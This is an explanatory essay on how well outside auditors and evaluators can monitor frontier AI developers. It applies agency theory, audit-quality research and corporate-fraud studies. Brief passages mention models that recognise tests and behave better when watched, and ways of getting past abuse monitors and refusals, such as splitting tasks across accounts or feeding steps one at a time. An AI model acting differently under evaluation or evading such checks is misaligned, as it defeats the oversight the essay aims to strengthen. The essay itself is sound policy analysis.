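# How well outside auditors and evaluators can monitor frontier AI developers

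## What outside monitoring of an AI developer involves

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier systems as those whose performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests, so the group of frontier developers changes as the technology advances. In outside monitoring, third parties that the developer does not control try to find out what its models can do, whether its safeguards work and whether it behaves as it claims to.

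The public sees a developer's products and whatever the company chooses to publish, usually a "system card" that describes a new model's properties and risks. Managers also know which models the company has trained but not released, and which versions its own staff use with wider permissions than any customer gets. They know how the company trained its models, what has gone wrong recently, which internal tests came out badly, and who objected to a release before it went ahead. Developers keep some of this secret for good reasons, since a rival could copy a training method and a criminal could use a detailed account of a safeguard to defeat it. Brundage and colleagues therefore argue that publication alone is not enough, and that independent experts have to examine the confidential material and publish conclusions that others can rely on.

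Many people have reason to want outside monitoring. Kahn points out in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) that consumers, businesses and governments currently have to trust what the companies tell them about their own safety tests. A large customer wants to know that a model hides no dangers before building on it. Insurers need a basis for setting prices, and some have excluded AI-related harm from their policies altogether. Investors worry about liabilities they cannot see. A developer's own assurances are weak evidence for any of these groups, even if its staff are honest. Brundage and colleagues mention two reasons, groupthink and commercial pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early. In September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI systems acted in ways their developers had not expected, executives of six technology companies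 signed a voluntary document at the White House. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they pledged among other things to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", two roles that involve rather different work.

### Evaluation, verification and audit

Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" to mean measuring or analysing the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that operates it. Verification is narrower and establishes whether one specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in a training run. An audit is an independent assessment that uses non-public information to verify a developer's claims and to judge its systems and practices against a stated standard. The standard may be a law, industry best practice or the company's own safety policy.

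For biological weapons, for example, an evaluator might measure how well a model answers questions about growing dangerous viruses. Someone verifying the developer's work might check that the developer ran its own virology test with the safeguards switched off, as it stated, and got the score it published. An auditor would do both and then check whether the company responded to that score as its safety policy required.

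The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts outside assessments by their use to the company. Some confirm the developer's own work by repeating a test or reviewing the reasoning from results to a safety claim. Others use methods the outsider chooses. In a third group, outsiders contribute expertise or staff to the developer's internal testing. This help can improve safety, but it is hardly monitoring, because the outsider is doing the company's work instead of checking it. The phrase "third-party testing" in a system card may refer to any of the three.

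Outsiders can examine what a model is able to do and how it tends to behave. They can also examine a safeguard, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests or the security around the files that contain the model. Or they can examine the company's decisions, including who approves a release, on what evidence, and what happens when a test goes badly. These tasks can require conflicting working conditions. Testers of a model want unlimited queries and no filters, but testers of the system that catches abusive customers need the company to treat them like any other customer. One known way to evade such a system is to split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces and spread them over several accounts, and a tester with a privileged account would learn little about whether the company notices this.

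Most outside work has dealt with models. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, assessors concentrated on capabilities and increasingly on tendencies such as deception. They knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture. They considered a few early reviews first steps, but thought auditing in the full sense was not yet an established practice.

Testing one product cannot verify a claim about every model in use at a company. Suppose a developer announces that every model its customers or staff use has safeguards against cyberattacks. An evaluator gets two weeks with the flagship product, sends it several thousand requests for help breaking into computers, and accurately reports that it refuses nearly all of them. This does not verify the announcement, because the company's engineers may be using a stronger, unreleased version whose filters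 they have switched off, and an evaluator who saw only one product through its public interface cannot know that version exists. To check the claim, someone would need a list of every model in use, records of how each is set up, and conversations with the people who run them.

Reading the first result as support for the second claim is what Brundage and colleagues call an "abstraction error", which means treating one part of a company as if it stood for the whole. They describe other ways this error can arise. The company may loosen a filter a week after the test. A model that refuses a request in a single chat may still carry out the harmful task when a program feeds it the steps one at a time. A thief who copies the model's files can run it without the public product's protections, however well those did in testing.

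### Who does the monitoring

Several non-profit organisations specialise in evaluation. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tests the capabilities of advanced models and has reviewed developers' written arguments about risk. Apollo Research focuses on deception by models, Transluce on methods for examining a model's internal workings, and SecureBio on biological dangers.

Governments have their own testers, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both have tested models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that they found safety problems that the developers addressed before launch.

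Commercial firms have entered the field more recently. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from Accenture, the consulting group that owns the AI firm Faculty, would work inside Anthropic with nearly the same access as employees. This is known as embedded evaluation. Smaller specialist firms such as Gray Swan and Haize Labs try to break safeguards.

Finally, some analysts work from public information. AI Lab Watch, SaferAI's ratings and the AI Safety Index grade developers on their published safety policies, and many academics test released products without asking permission.

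This is a small field. Brundage and colleagues put the non-profits and government institutes together at probably a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI. Recruitment is hard too, since, as Kahn notes, the few people with the right skills often get lucrative offers from the companies that they would be auditing. (Brundage has a position in this debate. He founded an institute, AVERI, which promotes independent audits of AI developers but does not conduct them.)

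### Kinds of access

What a monitor can find depends heavily on how much access the developer gives it. The usual terms for levels of access come from software testing, where a "black box" is a program whose inner workings the tester cannot inspect.

| Access | What the outsider gets | A question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends the model inputs and reads its outputs, nothing more | Does the product refuse to write malware? |
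| Grey-box | Also sees part of the working, such as the model's written reasoning or the probabilities behind its words | Did the model note in its reasoning that it might be in a test? |
| White-box | Also inspects the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) and activations (the numbers it computes while answering) | Does the model have an ability that it does not show in its answers? |
| Organisational | Reads documents, logs and training data, uses unreleased models, interviews staff | Did the company run the safety test that its policy requires? |

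Black-box, grey-box and white-box access are successive levels, each including the one before. Organisational access is separate. An assessor could have a complete copy of a model without knowing who approved its release, or read every memo about the release without ever running the model. In the invented case above, white-box access to the flagship product would not have helped, because the missing information was held in the company's records and by its staff.

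At the end of 2025, most evaluators had only black-box access, often through the same interface as ordinary customers. A few, mainly METR, Apollo Research and the two government institutes, had received deeper but still limited access. Brundage and colleagues have proposed a scale of "AI Assurance Levels", in which depth of access is one of the factors that determine how much confidence an audit deserves.

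### Monitoring quality

Accounting researchers have studied how to tell good auditors from bad ones for more than forty years, and much of their work starts from DeAngelo's *Auditor size and audit quality* (1981). She defined audit quality as the probability, as judged by the market, that an auditor will both "discover a breach in the client's accounting system" and report it, in the wording given by Simunic and Stein in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (1986). Hers is still one of the two most cited definitions, according to Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng in *Measuring Audit Quality*. The other, from DeFond and Zhang (2014), equates better audits with greater assurance that a company's financial reporting is of high quality.

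DeAngelo's version carries over easily to AI. Given that a serious problem exists,

monitoring quality = P(the monitor finds it) × P(the monitor reports it, once found).

Because the two chances multiply, a high chance of one cannot make up for a very low chance of the other. An expert team that finds 80 per cent of serious problems, but whose contract lets it publish only half of them, would have a quality of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. A less expert team that finds 50 per cent and publishes 90 per cent of those would reach 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and so would benefit the public slightly more.

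The chance of finding a problem depends on access, skill and time. NPR reports that SecureBio disclosed it had four business days to examine OpenAI's Astra model before release. Under AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions that several evaluation organisations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, and SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit the time it had. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave better, a difficulty that accountants do not have. This would lower the chance of finding a problem however long the test lasts.

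The chance that an auditor reports a problem it has found depends on its independence. DeAngelo argued that a client can tempt an auditor to keep quiet by threatening to take its future fees elsewhere. An auditor with many other clients has more to lose if the silence is discovered, so she expected large audit firms to be more independent. Simunic and Stein thought parts of this argument were vague, particularly why having more to lose should make an auditor better at discovering problems. *Does Size Matter? (2000)* found that among companies in possible financial distress, an audit office's larger clients were more likely to receive a warning about their survival, so auditors are not always gentler with big clients. An AI evaluator often risks losing access to the next model rather than a fee, but the temptation is similar.

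DeAngelo's definition ends with the report, but a report makes the public safer only if someone acts on it. The developer can fix the fault or delay a release, a customer can stop using the product, or a regulator can intervene. *Information Production, Misconduct Effort, and the Duration of Fraud*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, includes this step in a model of corporate fraud. Investors, regulators and board members watch for bad signals about a company and, because intervention is costly, act only when they see one. The model predicts that fraud ends sooner when more parties produce information and when they are better at detecting fraud. However, only fraudulent firms produce bad signals in the model, which makes the decision to act fairly easy. A worrying test result from an AI model may be a false alarm, and delaying a release is expensive, so the people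 who receive such a report have more reason to hesitate. If they act on half the reports they receive, the expert team's 0.4 falls to 0.2.

### Why a clean report is not enough

The same clean report could come from a good monitor at a safe company, a monitor that missed a problem, or one that found a problem and kept quiet. How reassuring the report is therefore depends on the quality of the monitoring. Let *p* be the probability of a serious problem before monitoring, and let *q* be the monitoring quality, meaning the probability that the monitor finds and reports a serious problem if there is one. Assuming that monitors never raise false alarms, the probability that there is a problem despite a clean report is *p*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *pq*). If *p* is 20 per cent, a clean report lowers the probability to about 2 per cent when *q* is 0.9 and to 13 per cent when *q* is 0.4, but leaves it at 20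 per cent when *q* is zero.

The Frontier Model Forum lists "treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence" among the common flaws in safety arguments. That is a little too strong as a general rule, since a capable searcher's failure to find something is some evidence that it isn't there. But outsiders seldom know how capable the searcher was.

Financial auditing has long had this problem. In *What exactly do we mean by audit quality?*, Francis (2023) writes that most audit reports are clean, and that most are probably correct in the narrow sense that the company neither fails nor commits fraud. But the same clean wording covers accounts of widely differing quality, and an auditor can follow every rule and still miss a fraud. Francis is also sceptical of judging audits by whether the auditor followed procedure, because the link between good procedure and good results is "more a matter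 of faith than established fact". The number of audits a developer has commissioned, or a certificate that it followed a standard, is weak evidence for the same reason.

Better evidence bears directly on one of the probabilities. To measure how likely monitors are to find a flaw, researchers can plant one and count how many monitors discover it. To measure how likely monitors are to report what they find, researchers can compare those who work under different contracts or are paid by different parties, ideally with the arrangement assigned at random. Failures discovered in other ways are also useful, because researchers can check who had been looking, what they could see and what they said. Evidence that developers act on findings includes repairs, delays and withdrawals that followed a finding. For example, developers fixed faults after AISI and CAISI tested their models, though they might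 have caught some of them unaided.

Francis argues that outsiders can at least partly observe the quality of financial audits, contrary to a common view he traces to DeAngelo. Investors can compare a company's audited earnings with what happens later, and corrections or bankruptcies eventually become public. Frontier AI developers publish no comparable figure at regular intervals, so poor monitoring can go unnoticed for much longer.

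## Agency theory on why outsiders monitor managers and when it works

Companies have paid for outside monitoring for well over a century, often when no law required it, even though managers usually have a large say in hiring the auditor who will check them. Economists explain this with agency theory, which studies what happens when one person makes decisions on another's behalf.

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, applied agency theory to the ownership of companies. They define an agency relationship as a contract under which one party, the principal, engages another, the agent, to perform a service and lets the agent make some of the decisions. Shareholders are principals, and managers are their agents. If both sides look after their own interests, managers will sometimes benefit themselves at the shareholders' expense.

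### A manager who owns part of the company

A founder who owns all of her company bears the full cost of moving into a grander office or overpaying a friend for supplies. Once she has sold 5 per cent of the shares, a dollar of company money spent on her comfort costs her only 95 cents, so she spends a little more. If she keeps only a tenth of the shares, that dollar costs her ten cents.

Jensen and Meckling modeled perks of this kind mathematically but suspected that another conflict mattered more. A manager with a small stake in the firm has less reason to look for profitable ventures or learn about a new technology, because most of the reward for her effort goes to other people.

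Investors can foresee this, so they pay less for the shares. Suppose the founder plans to sell 40 per cent of her company, and as manager she could take a private benefit that is worth $700,000 to her but costs the company $1 million. She would refuse it if she were the sole owner, but with 60 per cent of the shares she would accept, because her part of the cost is only $600,000. The buyers expect her to accept, so they value the whole company at $1 million less. She gets $400,000 less for the shares she sells, and the shares she keeps are worth $600,000 less. Even with the $700,000 benefit, she is $300,000 worse off. If an auditor who charges $100,000 could reliably stop her from taking the benefit, she would gain $200,000 by binding herself to hire one.

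Jensen and Meckling prove more generally that, as long as buyers judge the manager's future behaviour correctly on average, the original owner bears the whole fall in the company's value and so has a reason to want a monitor. The proof depends on that condition. If investors do not know that the private benefit exists, or cannot distinguish an auditor who would stop it from one who would not, the founder gains little by hiring a good auditor.

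### Why owners stop before they catch everything

Jensen and Meckling define agency costs as the sum of monitoring costs, bonding costs and residual loss. Monitoring costs are what the principal spends to control the agent, through budgets, pay schemes and operating rules as well as audits. Bonding costs are what the agent spends on guarantees to the principal, such as a contractual promise to have a public accountant audit the books. Residual loss is the harm the principal still suffers after both sides have spent what is worth spending.

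In the model, the original owner bears the cost of the audit whether the shareholders or the manager pays the auditor, because the cost lowers the share price. She therefore prefers the cheapest arrangement. A manager already collects most of the figures lenders would ask for, so it is often cheaper for the company to publish accounts and have an outsider vouch for them than for each lender to investigate. A frontier AI developer that writes a risk report and invites an outside reviewer to check it is bonding in much the same way.

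Jensen and Meckling assume that each extra dollar of monitoring prevents less loss than the one before, and conclude that owners will keep buying more until the marginal cost equals the marginal gain. In a hypothetical case, unmonitored managers would cost the owners 100, and each round of auditing costs 10. The first round prevents a loss of 40, the second 20, the third 12 and the fourth 6. The owners would buy three rounds and accept the remaining loss of 28, because the fourth round would cost more than it saves.

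| Rounds of auditing | Spent on auditing | Loss that remains | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | 30 | 28 | 58 |
| 4 | 40 | 22 | 62 |

The owners buy three rounds and accept a loss of 28, because a fourth round would cost 10 and save only 6. Jensen and Meckling warn against calling the remaining loss waste, and compare that mistake to calling the world inefficient because iron ore is not free. To show that it is waste, a critic would have to name a workable arrangement that costs less in total.

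Competition between companies does not remove the problem either. A firm will not lose its business to rivals if they all have agency costs as high as its own. The same would hold for AI developers that cut the same corners.

The owners in the table act together, which real shareholders often fail to do. An investor with a tenth of the shares who paid for the first round of monitoring alone would spend 10 and recover 4, so she would not buy it. Dispersed shareholders get monitoring mainly when the company buys it for all of them, and then managers help choose the monitor.

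### Audits that companies bought without being made to

If monitoring is worth having, some companies should have paid for it before the law required it. *Agency Problems, Auditing, and the Theory of the Firm* (Watts and Zimmerman, 1983) looked for evidence of this in the history of the independent audit. *The Problematical Nature of Auditor Independence* (Edwards and West, 2021) summarises Watts and Zimmerman's earlier argument, from 1979, that demand for audits came from the market because an expert, independent check made managers' reports more believable.

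American figures fit this well. In 1926, before any statute required audits, certified public accountants audited 82 per cent of the companies traded on the New York Stock Exchange. The share had reached 94 per cent by the time Congress held hearings on the Securities Exchange Act of 1934.

The British evidence is less clear. Professionally qualified accountants audited 725 of the 943 listed companies whose auditors in 1886 are known (77 per cent), and no law required limited companies to use qualified auditors until 1947. However, *Audit Market Investigation* recounts that an Act of 1844 had already required the companies it covered to appoint auditors of some kind, at least one of them chosen by shareholders. Some of the British demand for auditors may therefore have started with the law. The theory may also fit some countries better than others. Evans (2003), in *Auditing and Audit Firms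 in Germany before 1931*, uses a loose version of it to study what she calls a "peculiar development" of auditing institutions in Germany.

More seriously, companies can buy an audit for reasons unrelated to protecting shareholders, such as getting business advice or heading off stricter regulation. Edwards and West studied a Victorian service called the continuous audit, in which accountants checked the books throughout the year, and found 69 companies that used it. One shareholder reported in 1859 that large railway companies were paying £300 for it, when the average annual wage was below £50. Directors largely used the service to check the honesty and accuracy of their own employees, although its name suggested constant vigilance on behalf of investors.

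Sir John Easthope, a former railway chairman, told a parliamentary inquiry in 1849 that if the auditor was not entirely independent of the directors, "I should consider it better to have no audit at all". Because auditors could lack that independence, the early spread of auditing is good evidence that somebody found it worth paying for, but much weaker evidence that it restrained managers. Similarly, an AI developer's decision to volunteer for outside testing is better evidence that somebody finds the testing worthwhile than that it restrains the developer.

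### Analysts who watch without an invitation

Security analysts, who study companies to advise investors on which shares to buy, also monitor managers. By the 1970s many studies had found that funds that paid for this analysis did no better, after adjusting for risk, than someone who picked shares at random and held them. Some economists concluded that the analysts' work was a social waste.

Jensen and Meckling argued that if managers behave better because analysts are watching, every company's shares are worth more, and all shareholders gain, including those who never paid an analyst. Comparing investors who use analysts with investors who do not would therefore not show this gain.

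They also argued that if the amount of analysis was wrong, it must be too high, because shareholders who wanted more could pay for it directly and did not seem to. This argument is weak because an investor who benefits from other people's monitoring has good reason to let them pay for it. The lone investor in the table might badly want more monitoring and still buy none, because doing so would mean spending 10 to recover 4. Anyone who tests a released AI model and publishes the results for free is in a similar position, since most of the benefit goes to people who contribute nothing.

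### Does size make monitoring harder?

Jensen and Meckling expected total agency costs to rise as a company grows, because monitoring is probably "inherently more difficult and expensive in a larger organization". They also expected these costs to vary with the complexity and geographic spread of a firm's operations. They thought managers would stray further from owners' interests where their performance is hard to judge and their knowledge is so specific to the firm that replacing them is costly. These conditions fit frontier AI developers rather well. But Jensen and Meckling offer the point about size as a hypothesis, without data, and concede at the end of their paper that the theory does not yet cover very large corporations whose managers own little or no stock.

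Auditing may get harder as a company grows, partly because problems can lie in how its parts interact. Ten departments form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. If each pair needed a separate review, an auditor whose team grew in proportion to the company would fall steadily behind.

Some monitoring costs are fixed, however, which favours large companies. If it takes $2 million to learn how a developer trains and releases its models, that is 10 per cent of the value of a $20 million start-up but 0.01 per cent of the value of a $20 billion company. Total agency costs could therefore rise with size, as Jensen and Meckling expected, while the cost per dollar of company value fell.

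Large companies also attract more analysts, journalists, customers and researchers. If ten outsiders each have an independent 5 per cent chance of noticing a problem, the probability that at least one notices it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. But if all ten can see only the same public product, and the problem lies elsewhere, adding more observers does not help. More attention helps most when observers see different things, and outsiders with black-box access to an AI model mostly see the same thing. We cannot tell from theory alone which of these effects is larger.

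### How much monitoring would deter a shortcut

Monitoring can also prevent harm by making managers expect exposure. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI developer's managers could gain 100 by skipping a safety test and launching early. If the shortcut came to light, they would keep that gain but lose 400 in pay, reputation and future work. The shortcut stops being worthwhile when the probability of exposure reaches 0.25, because the expected penalty is then 100, equal to the gain.

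Now suppose that an auditor examines 20 per cent of the places where the problem could be, always finds it if it is in one of them, and reports half of what it finds. The probability of exposure is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. The expected penalty is 40, so the managers take the shortcut and expect a net gain of 60.

| Arrangement | Probability of exposure | Penalty | Expected penalty | Deters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
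| Auditor covers 20%, reports half | 0.10 | 400 | 40 | No |
| Covers 20%, reports everything | 0.20 | 400 | 80 | No |
| Covers 50%, reports half | 0.25 | 400 | 100 | Just |
| Covers 30%, reports 90% | 0.27 | 400 | 108 | Yes |
| Covers 20%, reports half, higher penalty | 0.10 | 1,000 | 100 | Just |
| Covers 20%, reports everything, higher penalty | 0.20 | 500 | 100 | Just |

If the auditor covers only 20 per cent of the places, the probability of exposure cannot exceed 0.20, even if the auditor reports everything it finds. Deterring the managers at a penalty of 400 requires a probability of 0.25, so better reporting alone is not enough. Raising coverage to half of the places would reach 0.25, even if the auditor still reports only half of what it finds.

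The company could also reduce the temptation by no longer tying bonuses to launch dates. If the shortcut was then worth only 40, the original auditor would be just good enough. A second source of information could also help, such as an employee with an independent one-in-six chance of exposing the shortcut, who would raise the total probability of exposure from 0.10 to 0.25.

The 20 per cent figure holds only if managers cannot predict where the auditor will look. If they know which files, models or teams are in scope, they can take the shortcut elsewhere, and the probability of exposure falls towards zero. An auditor with a fixed list of tests may therefore deter shortcuts less than one who examines a smaller area chosen at random.

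Penalties also have limits. A company cannot pay more than it owns, and a manager who plans to leave next year has less to fear from a damaged reputation. Jensen and Meckling expected managers who must keep going back to investors for money to behave better, but thought this effect would weaken towards the end of a career.

Deterrence works only on people who know they are doing something wrong. If a model has a dangerous ability that nobody at the company has noticed, no penalty will prevent the problem. Outside testing is then useful only if it finds the ability in time for someone to act. Many of the problems that model evaluators look for are of this kind.

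### The auditor has interests too

According to Edwards and West, critics of the market theory of auditing have argued for decades that auditors are themselves agents, with the same temptation to put their own interests first. The economist Jean Tirole worked out the consequences in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). In his model, a supervisor watches an agent who works for a principal. The supervisor sometimes obtains hard evidence about the agent's circumstances and sometimes learns nothing. He cannot forge evidence, but he can hide it and claim to have found none.

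An agent is willing to pay the supervisor to withhold evidence that would hurt the agent. The principal can prevent this by rewarding the supervisor for producing evidence, provided the reward is worth at least as much to the supervisor as the agent's offer. Supervision then costs the principal more than the supervisor's wages, and he gains less from it than he would if he didn't have to guard against collusion.

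Managers can influence a monitor without bribing it, by offering another year's contract, consulting work or, for an AI evaluator, early access to the next model. After studying audits of the largest listed British companies, the UK Competition Commission concluded in 2013 that auditors compete to satisfy management where its demands differ from those of shareholders. DeAngelo's point about future fees describes the same pressure.

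With collusion, raising the penalty from 400 to 1,000 might no longer be enough to stop the shortcut, because it also raises the most that managers would give to keep the auditor quiet. If the auditor then reported only a fifth of what it found, the probability of exposure would fall to 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the expected penalty would return to its original 40. Heavier penalties deter more reliably when managers cannot reward or punish the auditor.

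### Managers work on what the auditor measures

Most jobs consist of several tasks, some much easier to measure than others. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that if the tasks compete for a worker's time, a strong reward for the measurable one draws effort away from the rest. In the standard example, paying schoolteachers by their pupils' test scores encourages them to teach what is in the test and neglect things it does not capture, such as curiosity or clear speech.

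An AI developer faces this choice whenever outsiders publish a score. Suppose a safety team splits 100 hours a week equally between training the public model to refuse dangerous requests and controlling how the company's own staff use unreleased models. When an evaluator begins to publish refusal rates, the team moves 40 hours from internal controls to refusals, and the score improves. Whether the company is safer overall depends on how much protection those 40 hours of internal controls provided, which the score does not measure.

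Holmström and Milgrom showed that when an important task is hard to measure, it can be best to reward a measurable task only weakly, or not at all. Another remedy is to give the two kinds of task to different people, so that rewarding one does not draw effort away from the other. A monitor can also examine a wider range of tasks. In the example, even a rough check of internal controls might do more good than a more precise refusal score.

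Greater coverage helps if the problem doesn't move elsewhere, but measuring a narrow area more precisely can make the neglected areas worse. This is a reason for caution about the deterrence arithmetic, in which greater coverage always helps.

### When the harm falls on the public

For most of their analysis, Jensen and Meckling assume that outside owners care about a company only for its effect on their wealth. This simplification is reasonable for a theory of share ownership, but it leaves out people who own no shares and may still get hurt. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) note that companies building advanced AI may cause unpredictable and potentially severe harm to third parties who never consented to it.

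Suppose that the loss of 100 in the earlier table is harm from an unsafe model, and that the company bears only 30 per cent of it, through lawsuits and lost customers, while the public bears the rest. The first round of auditing still prevents harm of 40, but saves the shareholders only 12, which is enough to justify the price of 10. A second round would save them only 6, so they stop after the first. Harm of 60 remains, of which 42 falls on the public. Counting everyone's losses, three rounds would have been best, and would have reduced the harm to 28.

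The managers in this example may be serving their shareholders perfectly. Jensen and Meckling's agency costs could be close to zero while the public suffers badly. Improving ordinary corporate governance, which aligns managers with shareholders, would not prevent that harm, and could make it worse if shareholders are keener on a risky release than the managers are.

In the paper's discussion of debt, an owner who has put $10,000 into a company and borrowed $100 million has a strong incentive to gamble, because he keeps most of the winnings and his lenders bear most of the losses. Lenders know this, so they charge more, insist on restrictions or refuse to lend. The public is similarly exposed when an AI developer gambles, but it has no contract that lets it charge for the risk or enforce restrictions.

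Liability law can make the company pay for more of the harm, which would give shareholders a reason to buy more monitoring. In the example, they would buy the second round once the company bore half the harm, and the third once it bore about 83 per cent. But the company cannot pay more than it is worth, and courts may struggle to trace a harm to a particular model. Alternatively, someone other than the shareholders, such as a regulator, an insurer or a large customer, could demand the monitoring.

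### What this implies for AI audits

Stein and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to ask who should audit advanced AI. They take most of their framework from a related branch of economics that studies the costs of making and enforcing agreements. They apply it to nine auditing regimes, mostly in the United States, in fields including aviation, nuclear power, radio equipment and financial reporting.

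Public bodies did more of the auditing in industries where harm to outsiders could be severe, risks were uncertain, auditors needed sensitive information and companies' claims were expensive to verify. In aviation, for example, public bodies take a large part in designing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. For the security of radio-frequency devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies supervise them.

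*Public vs Private Bodies: Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations and Audits?* argues that auditors are likely to be lenient when the company they audit selects them, because they want to be selected again. The paper therefore recommends that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those that need grey-box or white-box access. It suggests that private firms under public oversight could handle black-box tests and audits of governance and security. The paper roughly estimates that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees for the work.

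The recommendations are reasonable given the theory, but the nine cases do not test it. Stein and colleagues say they did not measure how effective the audits were, and instead assume that a regime works well when the auditor's characteristics suit the industry's conditions. Their comparison shows where governments have chosen to audit directly, but governments may have chosen badly, or for reasons such as public alarm after an accident.

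Jensen and Meckling were fairly confident about which way their curves sloped but much less confident about how the slopes changed, and they wrote that only empirical evidence could determine the shapes. An auditor with more access to an AI developer very likely finds more, but evidence is needed to show whether a second month inside the company reveals nearly as much as the first or almost nothing. The right amount of monitoring depends on the answer, as does the choice between spending more on access and spending more on the auditor's independence. In the deterrence example, full reporting was not enough at 20 per cent coverage but would have been enough at 25 per cent.

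## Studies of auditors and analysts at large and complex companies

Jensen and Meckling expected monitoring to become harder as a company grows, but a large company also attracts more people with a reason to monitor it. Researchers have studied shareholder lawsuits, corrected accounts and sudden losses of analyst coverage to learn which effect is stronger. Most of the evidence comes from listed American companies, and it gives little support to the idea that some companies are too big to monitor. Complexity and rapid change seem to hinder monitoring more than size does, and how closely outsiders look also matters a good deal.

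### Who exposed large corporate frauds

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010, tried to identify who first revealed each large American corporate fraud from 1996 to 2004. They began with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits and kept the 501 against domestic companies with at least $750 million in assets. They then dropped suits that judges had dismissed, suits that settled for less than $3 million and several other groups that looked weak or irrelevant. The remaining 216 cases include Enron, WorldCom and HealthSouth. None of the 216 reached a verdict, so the frauds are alleged.

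For each case, the researchers read about 800 news articles to identify who brought the scandal to light. This was often not the person the press later called the whistleblower. They credited the exposure of Enron to the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, for example, rather than to Sherron Watkins, the employee the media called the whistleblower. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, have reason to hide their role, so the researchers credited them wherever bets against a company had risen unusually far in the three months before the news broke. To check the dates, they looked at share prices, which fell by about 20 per cent on average in the two days around each exposure.

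The company's own management or board revealed 64 of the frauds. Employees and outsiders exposed the other 152.

| Who brought the fraud to light | Cases | Share of the 152 | Share when costlier frauds count for more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Analysts | 21 | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Industry regulators and other public bodies | 20 | 13.2% | 9.3% |
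| Media | 20 | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 10 | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% | 2.3% |

Auditors go through a company's books every year, yet they exposed fewer of these frauds than journalists did. This may be partly because auditors who speak up risk losing the client. Half of the 16 auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with roughly 15 per cent of auditors at fraudulent companies that someone else exposed and 5 per cent at large companies in general. Some of the 16 may have resigned rather than been dismissed, but they lost the fees either way.

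Money also seems to affect who comes forward. Under American law, a person who reports a fraud against the government can collect 15 to 30 per cent of what the government recovers. Such frauds are common in healthcare, where employees exposed 41 per cent of the cases, compared with 14 per cent in other industries.

Dyck and colleagues also estimated that, after allowing for financial and career rewards, a potential whistleblower without inside information was 15 percentage points less likely to be the one who exposed a fraud. When they gave costlier frauds more weight, they could no longer distinguish the effect from zero, and they concluded that the difficulty of getting information stops mattering when the stakes are high. That conclusion is too strong, because the estimated coefficient shrank by only about a quarter while its margin of error grew by more than two thirds. Inside information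 may still matter a great deal in the largest cases.

The auditors' share of 10.5 per cent does not measure the chance that an auditor catches a fraud. An auditor who refuses to sign until the company corrects its figures may stop a fraud before it leads to a lawsuit, and nobody can count those cases. The sample also leaves out frauds that nobody discovered. Judging how well outsiders monitor large companies therefore requires an estimate of how much they miss.

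### How much fraud stays hidden

The same researchers used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest American audit firms and Enron's auditor, to make that estimate. After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had a strong incentive to look for problems they might otherwise inherit. Journalists and short sellers also searched these companies for similar fraud.

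Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, looked only at misconduct that had begun before the end of November 2001. Managers could not have foreseen the extra scrutiny, so it cannot have changed how much they cheated. The share of companies with an exposed fraud is the share that commit fraud multiplied by the chance of detection. If Andersen's clients had cheated as often as everyone else's, and if the searchers then found everything at Andersen's clients, it follows that

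chance of detection in normal times = share exposed among other companies ÷ share exposed among former Andersen clients.

The researchers compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies up to the end of 2003. Of these companies, 168 had to restate their accounts for something worse than a clerical error. The researchers' published ratio implies that 51 of the 168 were former Andersen clients (14.4 per cent of that group) and 117 were not (4.9 per cent). Dividing 4.9 by 14.4 gives a detection chance of 0.34.

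The estimated chance of detection was 0.29 for securities frauds that auditors helped to expose. It was higher for shareholder lawsuits of all kinds (0.47) and for SEC enforcement cases (0.52), but these measures depend partly on lawyers and regulators who had no special reason to pursue Andersen's former clients. Dyck and colleagues pooled the two measures that best fit the method and put the chance of detection at about one third, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45. From this they estimate that about 10 per cent of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

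The calculation would fail if Andersen's clients had been unusually dishonest. The researchers compared them with other companies on eight measures for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign of this. The two groups again looked much alike in 2004 to 2006, when the extra scrutiny had faded. The searchers probably missed some fraud, partly because about a quarter of the clients kept the same audit partner, who had moved to another firm, so the calculation probably understates how much fraud normally stays hidden. If the searchers found 80 per cent of the clients' fraud, the normal chance of detection would be about 0.26 instead of 0.33.

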